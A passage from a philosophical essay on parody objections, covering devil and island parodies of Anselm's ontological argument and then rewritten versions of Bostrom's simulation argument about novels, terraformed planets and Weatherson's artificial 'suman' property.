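Peter Millican built such a parody by changing only God's goodness. His AntiGod, as described by Nagasawa (2012), in *Is There a Shallow Logical Refutation of the Ontological Argument?*, is almost identical to God but "most effectively evil" instead of morally perfect. Seigal (2008), in *The Ontological Parody*, sets out a similar argument by the philosopher Michael Martin:

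1. By definition, nobody can conceive of anything more evil than the Absolute Evil One.
2. The Absolute Evil One would be more evil if it were real than if people only imagined it.
3. Therefore, the Absolute Evil One exists in reality.

Seigal supports the second line by comparing a real torturer with an imaginary one. The real torturer is more evil, because only he can hurt anyone.

Someone who believes Anselm's argument could also accept the parallel conclusion about the island, since God and an undiscovered perfect island could both exist. But they could not accept the parallel argument for the Absolute Evil One. God and the Absolute Evil One would both have to be all-powerful, and two all-powerful beings with opposite aims cannot both get what they want. So if the two arguments are equally good, both fail, because their conclusions contradict each other.

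Timothy Chambers (2000), in *On Behalf of the Devil*, argues that devil parodies can raise substantive difficulties that Gaunilo's island does not. He asks whether inverting Anselm's argument yields parallel proofs that a worst conceivable being exists, or that it does not. A proof that it does not exist could go as follows. Suppose existing makes anything better. Then a devil that exists is better than the same devil if it does not exist. So if the worst conceivable being existed, we could conceive of a worse one, the same being without existence. Therefore, the worst conceivable being does not exist.

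Martin's argument and this disproof reach opposite conclusions because Martin assumes that existence makes an evil being more evil, whereas the disproof depends on the assumption that existence makes it less bad. Anselm did not have to choose between these views, because both imply that existence makes a good being greater. But a defender who wants to reject AntiGod can choose the view that existence is good even for devils.

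The University of Oklahoma dissertation *Parodies and the Role of Medieval Ethical Concepts in the Ontological Argument* presents parodies of this general kind as the most plausible objection to ontological arguments. It argues that an argument linking existence to greatness can survive them only if its defender presupposes a medieval doctrine found in Augustine, Boethius and Aquinas. The doctrine is roughly that whatever exists is good in so far as it exists. The dissertation defends this as plausible. Many atheists will disagree, and Anselm meant his argument to persuade the Fool as well as people who share his view of existence.

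### Nagasawa's case against every parody

In *The ontological argument and the devil*, Nagasawa (2010) argues that the parody objection always fails. He says that any parody is either not structurally parallel to the ontological argument or not dialectically parallel to it, and that a critic who fixes both faults ends up with the ontological argument itself. Two arguments are structurally parallel if their premises and conclusions fit together in the same way. They are dialectically parallel only if an opponent who would grant the original's premises has as much reason to grant the parody's.

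Gaunilo's island can illustrate both conditions. Gaunilo compares his island only with other islands, whereas Anselm compares God with everything, and a defender could call this a structural difference. Gaunilo could remove it by speaking of an island than which no greater *being of any kind* can be conceived. But islands cannot think or act, and hardly anyone believes that an island could be greater than every conceivable person. An atheist might grant that she can conceive of a greatest being and still deny that she can conceive of an island that is such a being. The revised parody is therefore structurally parallel to Anselm's argument but not dialectically parallel. To make it as acceptable as Anselm's, Gaunilo would have to give the island unlimited knowledge, power and goodness and stop requiring it to be a piece of land, and he would then be arguing for God.

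This defence works only if the restriction to islands counts as a difference in structure. Both arguments can also be described as being about "an F than which no greater F can be conceived", where F is "being" for Anselm and "island" for Gaunilo. On that description, the original parody already has Anselm's structure. Govier and Juthe had the same difficulty in saying which features two parallel arguments must share. A defender can avoid it by granting that the structure is shared and denying that existence makes an island greater, but must then answer Oppy by explaining why existence makes other things greater.

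The point that a fully repaired parody becomes the original argument is also weaker than it sounds, because any parallel argument becomes its target once all their differences are removed. The point is a problem for critics only if each difference they want to keep spoils the comparison. AntiGod is a hard case for Nagasawa because it differs from God in only one respect. A defender of Anselm's proof has to explain, in terms an atheist has reason to accept, why evil cannot take the place of goodness.

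Some parodies do fail in the way Nagasawa describes. The philosopher Douglas Gasking offered one, a parody meant to show that God does not exist. Its premises are that creating the world is the most marvellous achievement imaginable, that an achievement is more impressive the greater the achiever's handicap, and that the greatest handicap would be not existing. On these premises, a creator who did not exist would be greater than one who did, so the greatest conceivable being does not exist.

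William Grey, who reconstructed the argument, supported the premise about handicaps with the example of a toothpick model of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which becomes more impressive when we learn that a quadriplegic built it using only his teeth. Prelević (2018), in *Gasking's Parody Re-examined*, replies that some handicaps make an achievement more impressive, while others, such as not existing, make it impossible. Gasking's premise is plausible only for handicaps that leave the achievement possible. Anselm's argument does not use that premise, so someone can reject the parody without finding fault with Anselm.

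### Parodies of modern versions

Oppy also gives a parallel argument whose conclusion is absurd only to some people. It concerns beings that could not exist alongside anything supernatural, which he calls "essentially supernaturally unaccompanied". If we apply Maydole's argument to the greatest conceivable being of this kind, we conclude that it exists, and therefore that there are no gods or spirits. Oppy himself thinks that supernatural beings are impossible, but he does not present this argument as a proof. He points out that the two arguments have contradictory conclusions, so they cannot both be sound. Someone who calls one successful and the other a failure, without a further reason, is assuming what is in dispute.

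Oppy suspects that the problem is Maydole's premise that the description refers to something at least possible. He compares the description to "the actually existent tallest Martian". We understand these words in some sense, but if there are no Martians, nothing in any possible situation fits them, because "actually" ties the description to the real world. Maydole's description may have the same problem. If the greatest conceivable being would have to exist necessarily, whether such a being is possible depends on whether there is one.

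Plantinga's own argument makes this dependence explicit. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is one of these. For Plantinga, a being is maximally excellent in a world if it is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good there. It is maximally *great* if it is maximally excellent in every possible world. His argument needs only one premise, that a maximally great being is possible. If it is possible, it exists in some world. To be maximally great in that world, it must be maximally excellent in every world, including ours. So an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being actually exists. The argument uses the logical system S5, in which what is possible or necessary is the same in every world.

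Millican (2023), in *Nagasawa's Maximal God and the Ontological Argument*, repeats Plantinga's steps with a rabbit. He calls a rabbit "bunnyquin" if its fur is naturally coloured in alternating red and yellow patches, and "omnibunnyquin" if it is bunnyquin in every possible world. If an omnibunnyquin being is possible, then a red and yellow rabbit actually exists. The logic is exactly the same as Plantinga's, so the comparison depends on whether the possibility premise is as plausible for the rabbit as it is for God.

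A theist can object that the parody about rabbits fails because rabbits depend on other things for their existence and God does not. Charles Hartshorne, who also defended an argument from necessary existence, made the same objection about islands. Martin replied that the islands we know of are dependent but that we can imagine one that is not, and Seigal agrees with him. This reply is weak, since picturing an island without thinking about its causes does not show that an island could exist without any. Millican does not need it, because he agrees that rabbits cannot exist necessarily and says that most atheists think the same about gods. To answer the parody, the theist then needs a reason to think that a god could exist necessarily, and Plantinga's logic does not provide one.

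Nagasawa argued that God must be possible if we define God as the being with the greatest *consistent* combination of knowledge, power and benevolence, because the definition itself requires consistency. Millican accepts that some combinations of these three qualities are consistent, because nearly every adult has a little of each. But no thinking being that we know of exists necessarily, so these examples do not show that necessary existence can be combined consistently with them. Similarly, it is much easier to grant that a red and yellow rabbit could exist than that one could exist in every possible world.

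### Detecting a flaw and locating it

Bertrand Russell observed that it is much easier to be persuaded that ontological arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* cites this to explain why the arguments have fascinated philosophers for almost a thousand years. Immanuel Kant gave the most famous objection, that existence is not a real predicate. Roughly, saying that a thing exists does not add another quality to our description of it. Nagasawa thinks that every objection to a properly formulated ontological argument needs a metaphysical assumption as contentious as Kant's.

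Millican claims to have found a flaw that requires no such assumption. He restates Anselm's argument in terms of concepts, which are greater if something real falls under them. The words "that concept than which no greater concept can be thought" then have several possible meanings:

- They could mean whichever concept is in fact the greatest. For an atheist, this might be the concept of Marcus Aurelius, the philosopher and Roman emperor, so the argument would not lead to God.
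- They could mean the concept that *would* be the greatest if something real fell under it. This is the concept of God, but an atheist can say without contradiction that nothing falls under it and that it is therefore less great than it would otherwise be.
- They could mean a concept that actually reaches the highest conceivable greatness. An atheist denies that any concept does, so the argument would assume what it is supposed to prove.

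Millican thinks Anselm's argument seems to work because readers move from one meaning to another without noticing. Nagasawa rejects this explanation, and so does Oppy, who is not trying to save the argument. In *More than One Flaw*, Oppy objects both to Millican's reconstruction of the argument and to his claim to have found its one fatal flaw.

Oppy's use of the island does not depend on settling this. He compares the premises in pairs, finds nothing that favours Maydole's argument over the parody, and concludes that Maydole's argument is "no good" because the island's existence is absurd. Non-believers can then dismiss it in good conscience. If Anselm's premises are no better supported than Gaunilo's, and Gaunilo's lead to something we know is false, then that support is not good enough to establish God's existence. Similarly, someone whose thermometer reads 30°C in ice water can stop relying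 on it before finding out which part is broken.

This shows that the argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion, but not that it has a false premise. Oppy goes further and says that no argument open to a successful parody is sound. But two sets of premises can be equally poorly supported even if one of them happens to be true. The weaker claim is still enough to defeat an ontological argument by the standard in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which counts one as successful only if it should make atheists and agnostics recognise a good reason to believe in God that they had not recognised before. Plantinga accepted that his own version perhaps does not prove its conclusion, and claimed only that it shows the conclusion is rational to accept.

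Oppy's verdict is also provisional, because it rests on finding "no evident reason" to treat beings and islands differently, and someone may still find one. Separately, Millican thinks it would be reasonable to suspect a trick in Anselm's argument even without knowing how it worked, because atheism only denies that something exists, and he does not see how so simple a claim could contradict itself.

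Defenders can also revise an argument that a parody has discredited. When Hartshorne and Plantinga replaced existence with necessary existence, Gaunilo's island was no longer an exact parallel, and critics had to invent islands and rabbits that exist necessarily. Millican's diagnosis of Anselm's argument is more specific than a parody. If he is right, a defender has to derive a contradiction from atheism while keeping to one meaning of Anselm's phrase.

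## The simulation argument rewritten about novels and terraformed planets

Anselm's proof does not depend on how the physical world works, but many arguments do, and changing the subject of such an argument also changes the evidence for its premises. The simulation argument is one of these, because it relies on estimates of what future computers could do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three statements is true:

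1. Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to become technologically mature, meaning that they have most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Almost no mature civilisations are interested in running detailed simulations of people like their ancestors.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in computer simulations.

Bostrom adds that if the third statement is true, we should be almost certain that we live in a simulation. His argument does not establish which of the three is true.

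### How the simulation argument works

Bostrom assumes what he calls substrate-independence, the idea that a system has conscious experiences if it carries out the right computational processes, whether it is made of nerve cells or silicon. He needs to assume only that a computer would have experiences if it replicated the processes of a human brain in enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells.

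He also argues that a mature civilisation could run a huge number of simulations. He uses estimates of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for a human brain, which gives 10^33 to 10^36 operations for the mental lives of everyone who has ever lived. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second. It could therefore simulate the whole mental history of humanity using about a millionth of its capacity for one second.

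The rest is arithmetic. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations that mature, *i* the fraction of those that are interested in running simulations, *N* the average number of simulations that an interested civilisation runs, and *H* the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it matures. For every *H* people who live outside simulations, there are *p* × *i* × *N* × *H* people inside them. So

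simulated fraction = (*p* × *i* × *N* × *H*) / (*p* × *i* × *N* × *H* + *H*) = (*p* × *i* × *N*) / (*p* × *i* × *N* + 1).

If 1% of civilisations mature, 1% of those are interested, and each interested civilisation runs a million simulations, then *p* × *i* × *N* = 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and the simulated fraction is 100/101, or about 99%. Since Bostrom thinks that *N* is extremely large, the fraction can be low only if *p* or *i* is close to zero.

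Bostrom uses a restricted principle of indifference to get from this fraction to our own chances. If a fraction *x* of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing about our experiences suggests which group we belong to, our confidence that we are simulated should be *x*. He compares this to carrying a genetic sequence with no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry it, someone who has not been tested should think they have a 30% chance of carrying it.

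In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), Bostrom and Kulczycki report a mistake in the formula. The formula uses one average population for all civilisations, although those that run simulations may have far fewer people than the others. For example, suppose only two civilisations ever exist. One matures after a billion people have lived and simulates their history 1,000 times, which creates a trillion simulated people. The other never matures, but 999 trillion people live in it. The formula implies that over 99% of people are simulated, but the true fraction is about 0.1%.

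Their first repair is to assume that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor. They calculate that the argument works if civilisations that never run many simulations have, on average, at most a million times as many people as those that do. Their second repair is to compare only people who occupy the same place in history. For example, at most one person in each history has the billionth-closest birth to the invention of the first 1 MHz processor. If that person asks whether they are simulated, only the number of simulated and unsimulated histories matters, however many people each contains. A later paper, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, finds errors in both repairs, proves corrected versions, and argues that these are much less impressive than the originals appeared.

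The philosopher David Chalmers, in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, objects that the list of options is too short. Conscious simulations might be impossible, for example, or might need too much computing power. Bostrom assumes these possibilities are false, but Chalmers would add them to the list, because he finds Bostrom's division between assumptions and options fairly arbitrary.

### The Reading Argument

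Bostrom also wrote a short version, *The Simulation Argument* (2003), for the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. By March 2004, a writer using the pseudonym Sonny Moonie had rewritten it almost sentence by sentence, and later posted the result online as *The Reading Argument* (2006). It replaces computer simulations with novels in the minds of extremely capable readers.

| | Bostrom | Moonie |
|---|---|---|
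| What the mind runs on | A computer | The mind of someone reading a novel |
| What we still lack | Powerful hardware and advanced programming | Great powers of concentration and advanced skill as authors |
| Where the details come from | A scan of a human brain | A detailed biography, which novelists turn into fiction |
| Evidence of capacity | Designs for computers that molecular manufacturing could build | Designs for libraries that molecular printing could produce |
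| Option 1 | Almost no species becomes technologically mature | Almost no species becomes "literarily mature" |
| Option 2 | Almost no mature civilisation wants to simulate minds like ours | Almost no mature civilisation wants to read and write about minds like ours |
| Option 3 | You are almost certainly in a simulation | You are almost certainly in the reading of a novel |

Bostrom suggests that some dangerous technology might destroy every advanced civilisation, and Moonie replaces the technology with a dangerous literary theory. Moonie ridicules Bostrom's scenario in the opening lines but does not say which premise is wrong. A note under the post calls it "just a word-substitution parody".

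Moonie's conclusion is only that at least one of the three options is true, although the joke depends on the third. The conclusion is false only if all three are false, and nobody knows that they are. The second is easy to believe, since a civilisation that wanted to create people could use computers and would have little reason to do it by reading. Moonie's conclusion may therefore be true, so it cannot show that Bostrom's reasoning leads to something false.

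Moonie's version does reveal a problem with a later step. In the newspaper essay, Bostrom says that we know little about which option is true, so it might be reasonable to divide our confidence roughly evenly among the three. Moonie does the same, which gives about a one-in-three chance that we are characters in a novel. If someone wrote two more versions, about plays and dreams, the same reasoning would give a one-in-three chance that almost all minds like ours run on computers, and the same chance for novels, plays and dreams. At most one of these can be true, but the four probabilities add up to 4/3.

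Ignorance therefore cannot always justify an even split. Bostrom's restricted principle of indifference does not require an even split among his three options, because it applies only to the question of which observer we are. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and prefers not to name a number.

### Whether the premises carry over to novels

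The indifference principle also applies to novels. If characters in novels had experiences like ours and vastly outnumbered everyone else, we would have as much reason to think we were characters as we have in Bostrom's case to think we are simulated.

The popularity of ordinary novels is not evidence that advanced civilisations would want to read in the way the argument requires. The premise about interest seems stronger for novels than for ancestor simulations, because people already read a great many novels and nobody has ever run an ancestor simulation, but ordinary readers do not reproduce a character's mental life. Chalmers asks whether the events of a novel take place in the reader's head, and answers that a reader's mind does not usually contain anything like an interactive model of the character's world. Moonie recognises the problem and requires readers who can visualise every mental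 process in a character's life, which nobody does today.

Moonie measures capacity by the length of books, but a book on a shelf computes nothing, so the relevant limit is what the reader's mind can do. By one of the estimates that Bostrom uses, a human brain performs about 10^16 operations per second. A reader who worked through one operation each second would need about 300 million years to produce one second of a character's life. A mind would need something like the power of Bostrom's planet-sized computer to read whole populations into existence. If such minds are possible, the premise about capacity carries over to novels, but the evidence for it is still evidence about computers.

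Neither Bostrom nor Moonie says explicitly what happens to the remaining premise, the one about consciousness, but we can infer it from their texts by considering two kinds of reading.

Suppose first that the reader's mind carries out every process in the character's mind, in as much detail as Bostrom requires of a computer. The reader is then running a simulation without a computer. Living in such a novel is one way of living in a simulation, so the Reading Argument becomes an instance of Bostrom's argument. Nagasawa makes a similar claim about Anselm's proof, that a repaired parody of it becomes the proof itself. The Reading Argument's third option sounds more absurd than Bostrom's only because the word "novel" makes us think of ordinary reading.

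Now suppose that the reader merely imagines what the character does and feels, as we do when reading *Anna Karenina*. Then the processes of the character's mind do not take place anywhere, and substrate-independence gives no reason to think that the character has experiences. There are no conscious characters to outnumber us, and the argument fails at its first premise.

Moonie needs both a plausible premise about consciousness and an absurd conclusion, but neither kind of reading provides both. Chalmers draws a similar conclusion about role-playing games. We can plausibly know that we are not in an ordinary game of *Dungeons and Dragons*, because it could not support our detailed perceptions. If a game were rich enough to support them, the hypothesis that we are in it would be a more standard version of the simulation hypothesis.

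Chalmers's longer list of options makes the difference between the two arguments easier to see. If we add "reading does not create conscious people" to Moonie's three options, hardly anyone will deny that at least one of the four is true, because almost everyone already accepts the new one. Adding "computers cannot be conscious" to Bostrom's list also weakens his conclusion, but much less. Bostrom reports that cognitive scientists and philosophers of mind widely, though not universally, accept that computers can be conscious.

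### Minds inside other minds

A critic could still use the novel to attack substrate-independence itself. If that assumption is true, a reader who concentrated hard enough might create a second conscious person, which some people will find unbelievable. *The Chinese Room Argument*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several similar cases that philosophers have argued about for decades. In one, Ned Block imagined the citizens of China phoning one another in the same pattern as neurons signaling in a brain. He asked whether the whole population could then be in pain although no individual citizen was.

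John Searle's example is closer to Moonie's. He imagined memorising a computer program for answering questions in Chinese and doing all its calculations in his head. He would still not know the Chinese word for "hamburger", so he concluded that running the program does not produce understanding. Block and David Cole replied that his head would contain two people, one who speaks only English and one who speaks only Chinese. If they are right, a reader could contain a character whose experiences the reader does not share.

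Searle's argument is about computers, so anyone who accepts it for Moonie's readers also has reason to doubt Bostrom's premise. Someone who believes in conscious computers but not in conscious characters has to explain why the same computation would produce experiences in a computer but not in a reader's mind. Bostrom allows for such an explanation, because he assumes only that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, not that every other system that could run the program would be.

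The forum post *Does the simulation argument even need simulations?* argues that a simulation only turns one large number into another, and that the starting state and the rule already determine the whole series. If running the program adds nothing, a universe that someone has merely described in full would be as real as one that a computer simulates. By the same reasoning, conscious people could exist in a novel that nobody has read.

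One commenter replied that if running the program adds nothing, then running a simulation full of suffering people harms nobody, because the rule for it already exists. Bostrom's assumption does not have this consequence, because it concerns systems that carry out the processes of a brain, and a written rule does not carry out anything.

Making the simulation argument about living brains instead of computers can also make it more secure. *Innocence Lost* (Dainton 2002) considers experiences that future technology might produce by stimulating a living brain. People with brain implants might visit a simulated past for history lessons or entertainment, with false memories temporarily replacing their own. We already know that brains can have experiences, so this version would survive even if computers could never be conscious.

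Dainton counts days instead of whole lives, because few people would want to spend much of their lives in the past. The six billion people alive in 2002 lived through just over two trillion days that year. If people in the future spent as many days in realistic simulations of that year, someone who seemed to be living in 2002 would have about an even chance of really living then. Dainton avoids Moonie's difficulty because his premise about consciousness has better support than Bostrom's. However, the technology is still speculative, and nobody knows how often people would use it.

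### Terraformed planets and new universes

Bostrom agrees that the form of his argument is general. In the FAQ, he applies it to terraforming, which means making a planet habitable. Either almost no civilisations at our stage ever become capable of terraforming, or almost all of those that do decide against it, or we almost certainly live on a planet that an advanced civilisation terraformed and seeded with life. To match the simulation argument, he says, this "terraformation argument" would need several questionable assumptions:

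- Civilisations cannot directly detect whether someone terraformed their planet.
- Each civilisation that decides to terraform does so to a large number of planets.
- Creatures like us evolve on those planets.
- Enough civilisations arose early enough to have terraformed many planets by now.

The result depends heavily on the second and third assumptions. Suppose again that 1% of civilisations mature, 1% of those are interested, and populations are equal. If each interested civilisation terraforms a million planets and creatures like us evolve on all of them, about 99% of such creatures live on terraformed planets. If only one planet in a thousand produces creatures like us, the figure falls to about 9%. If each civilisation terraforms only ten planets, it is at most 0.1%. Bostrom supports his large number of simulations with calculations of computing power, but he offers no comparable estimate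 for planets.

Planets and simulations differ in a way that affects the last assumption. Life on Earth began more than three billion years ago, so any civilisation that seeded it must have been able to do so at that time. People on a terraformed planet can work out how old the universe is, as we can. But the date that simulated people observe is part of the simulation, so a simulation of the twenty-first century could run at any later time.

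This difference affects an earlier version of the argument by the writer Lincoln Cannon, who says that Bostrom updated the FAQ at his request. In *Generalized Simulation Argument*, Cannon (2008) accepts the simulation argument and wants to extend it. In his version, either we almost certainly live on a terraformed and seeded world, or we will almost certainly never terraform and seed many worlds like our own. He makes the same argument about universes, and then about created worlds of every kind, which he calls the "Creation Argument" and uses in his New God Argument.

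For terraforming, the two halves can both be false, although Cannon holds that they cannot. If humans are the first civilisation in the universe and go on to terraform a thousand planets, where creatures like us evolve, then we will have terraformed many worlds but nobody terraformed ours. If we knew that we were going to succeed, that would be some evidence that earlier civilisations could have terraformed planets too. But Earth could not be one of the planets that we will terraform.

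A similar objection exists for simulations. Chalmers reports that many philosophers would say someone who creates a trillion simulated people knows they are not one of the simulated people. Bostrom disagrees when the simulated people have exactly the same experiences as their creator, including that of creating simulations. Cannon cannot give this answer about planets, because people on a planet we seed in the future will not experience living on Earth today.

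Bostrom's first condition, that civilisations cannot tell which group they belong to, also explains why another parallel argument fails, one Chalmers attributes to the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll reasons that, on the usual assumptions of the simulation argument, most observers live in impoverished universes, where nobody could build many simulations. By analogy with that argument, we should almost certainly live in one too. But our universe seems rich enough for many simulations, so the reasoning must contain a mistake.

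Chalmers replies that the simulation argument should count only observers with experiences like ours, and that our experiences are evidence of a rich universe. Similarly, someone looking at Oslo's city hall should not conclude that they are probably outside Norway just because most people live elsewhere.

Terraforming also raises a difficulty for Bostrom's own formula, which counts only simulated people and those who live before their civilisation matures. Chalmers points out that a mature civilisation might re-enact human history with living people on terraformed planets. These people would have experiences like ours without being simulated. If there were 100 of them for every original person, in addition to the 100 simulated people in the first example, the simulated fraction would be 100/201, or about half.

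Chalmers thinks that claims about physical resources can support the assumption that simulated people would greatly outnumber unsimulated people. If Bostrom's estimates are right, for example, a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate all of human history at least a million times per second, whereas a habitable planet of the same mass could re-enact it only once in many thousands of years.

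Bostrom's other replacement, the "cosmoformation argument", is about the possibility that an advanced civilisation could use some unknown technology to create universes, and that ours is one of them. Bostrom considers this version easy to write out but expects to learn less from it. It could be true because no civilisation can create universes, which would not surprise anyone. He based his estimates of computing power on designs compatible with known physics, but he has no such design for making a universe. He also suspects that people would be less shocked to learn that intelligent beings in a parent universe had created ours than to learn that they live in a computer simulation.

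Bostrom writes that arguments of this form "have to be evaluated on their merits". Someone who rejects the terraformation argument because earlier civilisations had too little time can still accept the simulation argument, which doesn't depend on when we seem to live. An objection to the principle of indifference, such as the philosopher Brian Weatherson's, would threaten all of these arguments, because each uses the principle to infer what we are from what most observers like us are.

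## The simulation argument with an artificial property in place of "simulated"

Unlike Moonie and Cannon, the philosopher Brian Weatherson kept the simulation argument's story and changed one property in a premise. In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), he grants for the sake of argument that conscious simulated people, whom he calls Sims, will greatly outnumber humans (people who are not simulated). He rejects the inference from "most people like me are Sims" to "I am probably a Sim".

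That step relies on Bostrom's restricted principle of indifference, which matches your credence in being a Sim (your degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) to the proportion of Sims among observers like you. Since Bostrom defends it with his genetic comparison, Weatherson takes him to rely on a more general rule:

For any property F, credence(I am F, given that a fraction *x* of observers like me are F) = *x*.

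If this holds for every property, a critic can replace "is a Sim" with any other property. Weatherson designed one that makes the result absurd.

### Sumans and hims

Weatherson imagines Rat, a perfectly rational person in our position. Last night she stubbed her toe while rocking in her chair, drinking vodka, watching baseball, listening to bootleg recordings of the Go-Betweens and thinking about the simulation argument. Let C be the property of having had an experience almost exactly like that. Rat knows that she has C, and is confident that hardly anyone else does. Weatherson uses C to define two new properties:

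- A *suman* is a human with C or a Sim without C.
- A *him* is a Sim with C or a human without C.

Since almost nobody has C, nearly all Sims are sumans and nearly all humans are hims. If more than 90% of observers are Sims, then more than 85% are sumans. Rat doesn't know whether she is a Sim, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman. By the rule, she should have a credence above 0.9 that she is a Sim and above 0.85 that she is a suman.

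Anyone who is both a Sim and a suman lacks C. Since Rat's credences cannot add up to more than 1, her credence that she is both must be above 0.9 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75. So her credence that she lacks C must also be above 0.75, and her credence that she has it must be below 0.25. But Rat knows that she has C, because she remembers last night.

This result is more damaging than Moonie's because Rat can rule out that she is probably wrong about her toe, whereas we may be unable to rule out that we are characters in a novel. The general rule is therefore false if it applies to "suman". Bostrom's argument avoids this objection only if a narrower rule applies to "Sim" and not to "suman".

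### Four readings of the rule

Weatherson considers four versions of the rule. Bostrom rejects the simplest, which covers Rat's present credences about every property. Rat may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be confident that she likes them, because she knows her own tastes.

A natural repair is to apply the rule to a property only if Rat does not know whether she has it. This excludes liking spaghetti westerns, but it does not exclude being a suman, so the contradiction about her toe remains.

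One could also exclude any property about which Rat knows something more specific. Because she has C, she knows that if she is a suman, she is a human one, and that if she is a Sim, she is a Sim who is a him. This version therefore excludes "Sim" as well as "suman", and no longer supports Bostrom's conclusion.

The last version applies the rule only to Rat's prior credences, those she would have before considering her particular evidence. Weatherson finds this version reasonable. But to reach a conclusion about what Rat should think now, Bostrom also needs the premise that all of her evidence is just as likely if she is a Sim as if she is human. Weatherson gives three reasons to doubt this premise.

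First, Rat's evidence may include more than her experiences. Some philosophers, called externalists, hold that a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from a person who hallucinates one, even if neither could tell the difference. On this view, Rat may have evidence that no Sim could have.

Second, two facts can each be independent of a hypothesis even if the two together are not. If someone tosses two fair coins, learning only that the first landed heads doesn't change the probability that they match, and neither does learning only that the second landed heads, but learning both proves that they match.

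Third, Weatherson suspects a fallacy. Having no reason to think that C is more likely for humans than for Sims does not give us a reason to think it equally likely for both, which the premise requires. If it did, we could show in the same way that C is equally likely for sumans and hims, and the contradiction would return.

Weatherson concludes that Rat may be confident that she is human, since nobody has given her a good reason not to be. He does not conclude that she must be confident.

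### The comparison with "grue"

Weatherson modelled his property on "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1955). In a simple version, an object is grue if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we infer that all emeralds are green, a critic can infer in the same way that all emeralds are grue, which means that any emerald nobody examines before 2100 is blue.

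The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to dismiss the word, because a definition of "green" can mention a date too. Suppose "bleen" applies to blue things that someone examines before 2100 and to green things that nobody examines before then. A person who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

Weatherson's properties are symmetrical in the same way. A human is a suman with C or a him without C, and a Sim is a him with C or a suman without C. (The online copy of the paper misprints the definition of "Sim", repeating that of "him".) He concludes that no restriction based only on the form of the definitions could allow "Sim" and exclude "suman".

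A defender of Bostrom might say that being human is a natural property and being a suman an artificial one. Weatherson answers that this gets Goodman's lesson backwards. Evidence about emeralds should affect our confidence that they are green much more than our confidence that they are grue. Yet on Bostrom's view, Rat's evidence should not change her confidence that she is human, but should greatly change her confidence that she is a suman.

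This answer is too quick, because evidence often has no bearing on whether someone has a natural property. Suppose Rat lives in a town where 90% of people have rhesus-positive blood. Stubbing her toe gives her no evidence about her blood type, however natural a property that is. We can also define an artificial property that belongs to rhesus-positive people without C and rhesus-negative people with C. About 90% of the town has it, so Weatherson's calculation would again make Rat doubt that she stubbed her toe. But she should still be about 90% confident that her blood is rhesus-positive. The calculation refutes the unrestricted rule, but it doesn't show that Rat may ignore the proportion of rhesus-positive people, or the proportion of Sims.

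### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom replied in 2005 that Weatherson had misinterpreted the principle, had given no sound argument against the correct interpretation, and had not addressed the original paper's arguments for it. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, reports that Bostrom does agree with Weatherson that the rule is reasonable only for credences a person has before taking account of their particular evidence. This is Weatherson's fourth reading, under which Rat's situation involves no contradiction.

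Suppose, for example, that there are 9,000 Sims and 1,000 humans, and that nine Sims and one human have C, so it is equally common in both groups. The sumans are the 8,991 Sims without C and the one human with it, or about 90% of everyone. Before Rat considers her evening, she should be about 90% confident that she is a Sim and about as confident that she is a suman. Once she takes into account that she has C, she should still be 90% confident that she is a Sim but only 10% confident that she is a suman, because nine of the ten people with C are Sims and only one is a suman.

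Weatherson can ask why we should assume that C is equally common among humans and Sims. If nine humans and one Sim had C, Rat's credence in being a suman would stay at about 90%, and her credence in being a Sim would fall to 10%. This would require humans to be 81 times as likely as Sims to have C.

That could be true of one odd experience, but not of everyone's. Suppose we sort all 10,000 people into groups of ten by their most distinctive experience. If every group contained nine humans, there would be 9,000 humans, but there are only 1,000. So if everyone made up their own version of "suman" from an experience they knew they had had, and bet on being one, nine in ten would lose. Bostrom uses similar reasoning against the suggestion that we live before anyone has made simulations. If everybody with experiences like ours guessed that, almost all of them would be wrong.

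This difference between the two properties is principled and does not depend on which words we start with. Rat chose C *because* she had it, so we should expect C to affect whether she is a suman. But the count concerns people in general, and it leaves open whether something in Rat's own evidence favours being human. Bostrom argues for independence on the ground that we have no information for predicting how Sims' experiences would differ from ours. Geneticists can check whether a genetic sequence has noticeable effects, whereas nobody has compared Sims with humans. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson objects that indifference principles usually involve confusing risk (roughly, knowing the odds) with uncertainty (not knowing them).

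Birch points out another difference between the simulation case and the gene case. Our estimates of what computers can do come from observing our own world, and if that world is a simulation, they may be wrong about the world outside it. He therefore changes the gene example so that someone tells you that 60% of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you are a carrier, the true figure could be much lower or much higher, so it is no longer clear that your credence in being a carrier should be at least 60%.

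Bostrom answers objections of this kind by considering both possibilities. If we are in a simulation, simulations exist and his third option is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is reliable and his original argument applies. This reply may save the claim that at least one of his three options is true, but Birch's example shows that the reply does not settle how confident we should be that we are Sims.

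Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, rebuilds the argument from the exchange between Weatherson and Bostrom. He compares it to the reasoning of a smoker who knows that one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer and, with no other relevant information, puts her own chance at 1/15. Thomas needs a group that contains many Sims but is specific enough that the rest of his evidence makes little difference. If he describes the group in too much detail, it will contain no Sims, but if he leaves out too much, the omitted details may show that he is human. He provisionally chooses people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. Rat's toe would then be one of the details he leaves out, because it seems irrelevant to whether she is a Sim.

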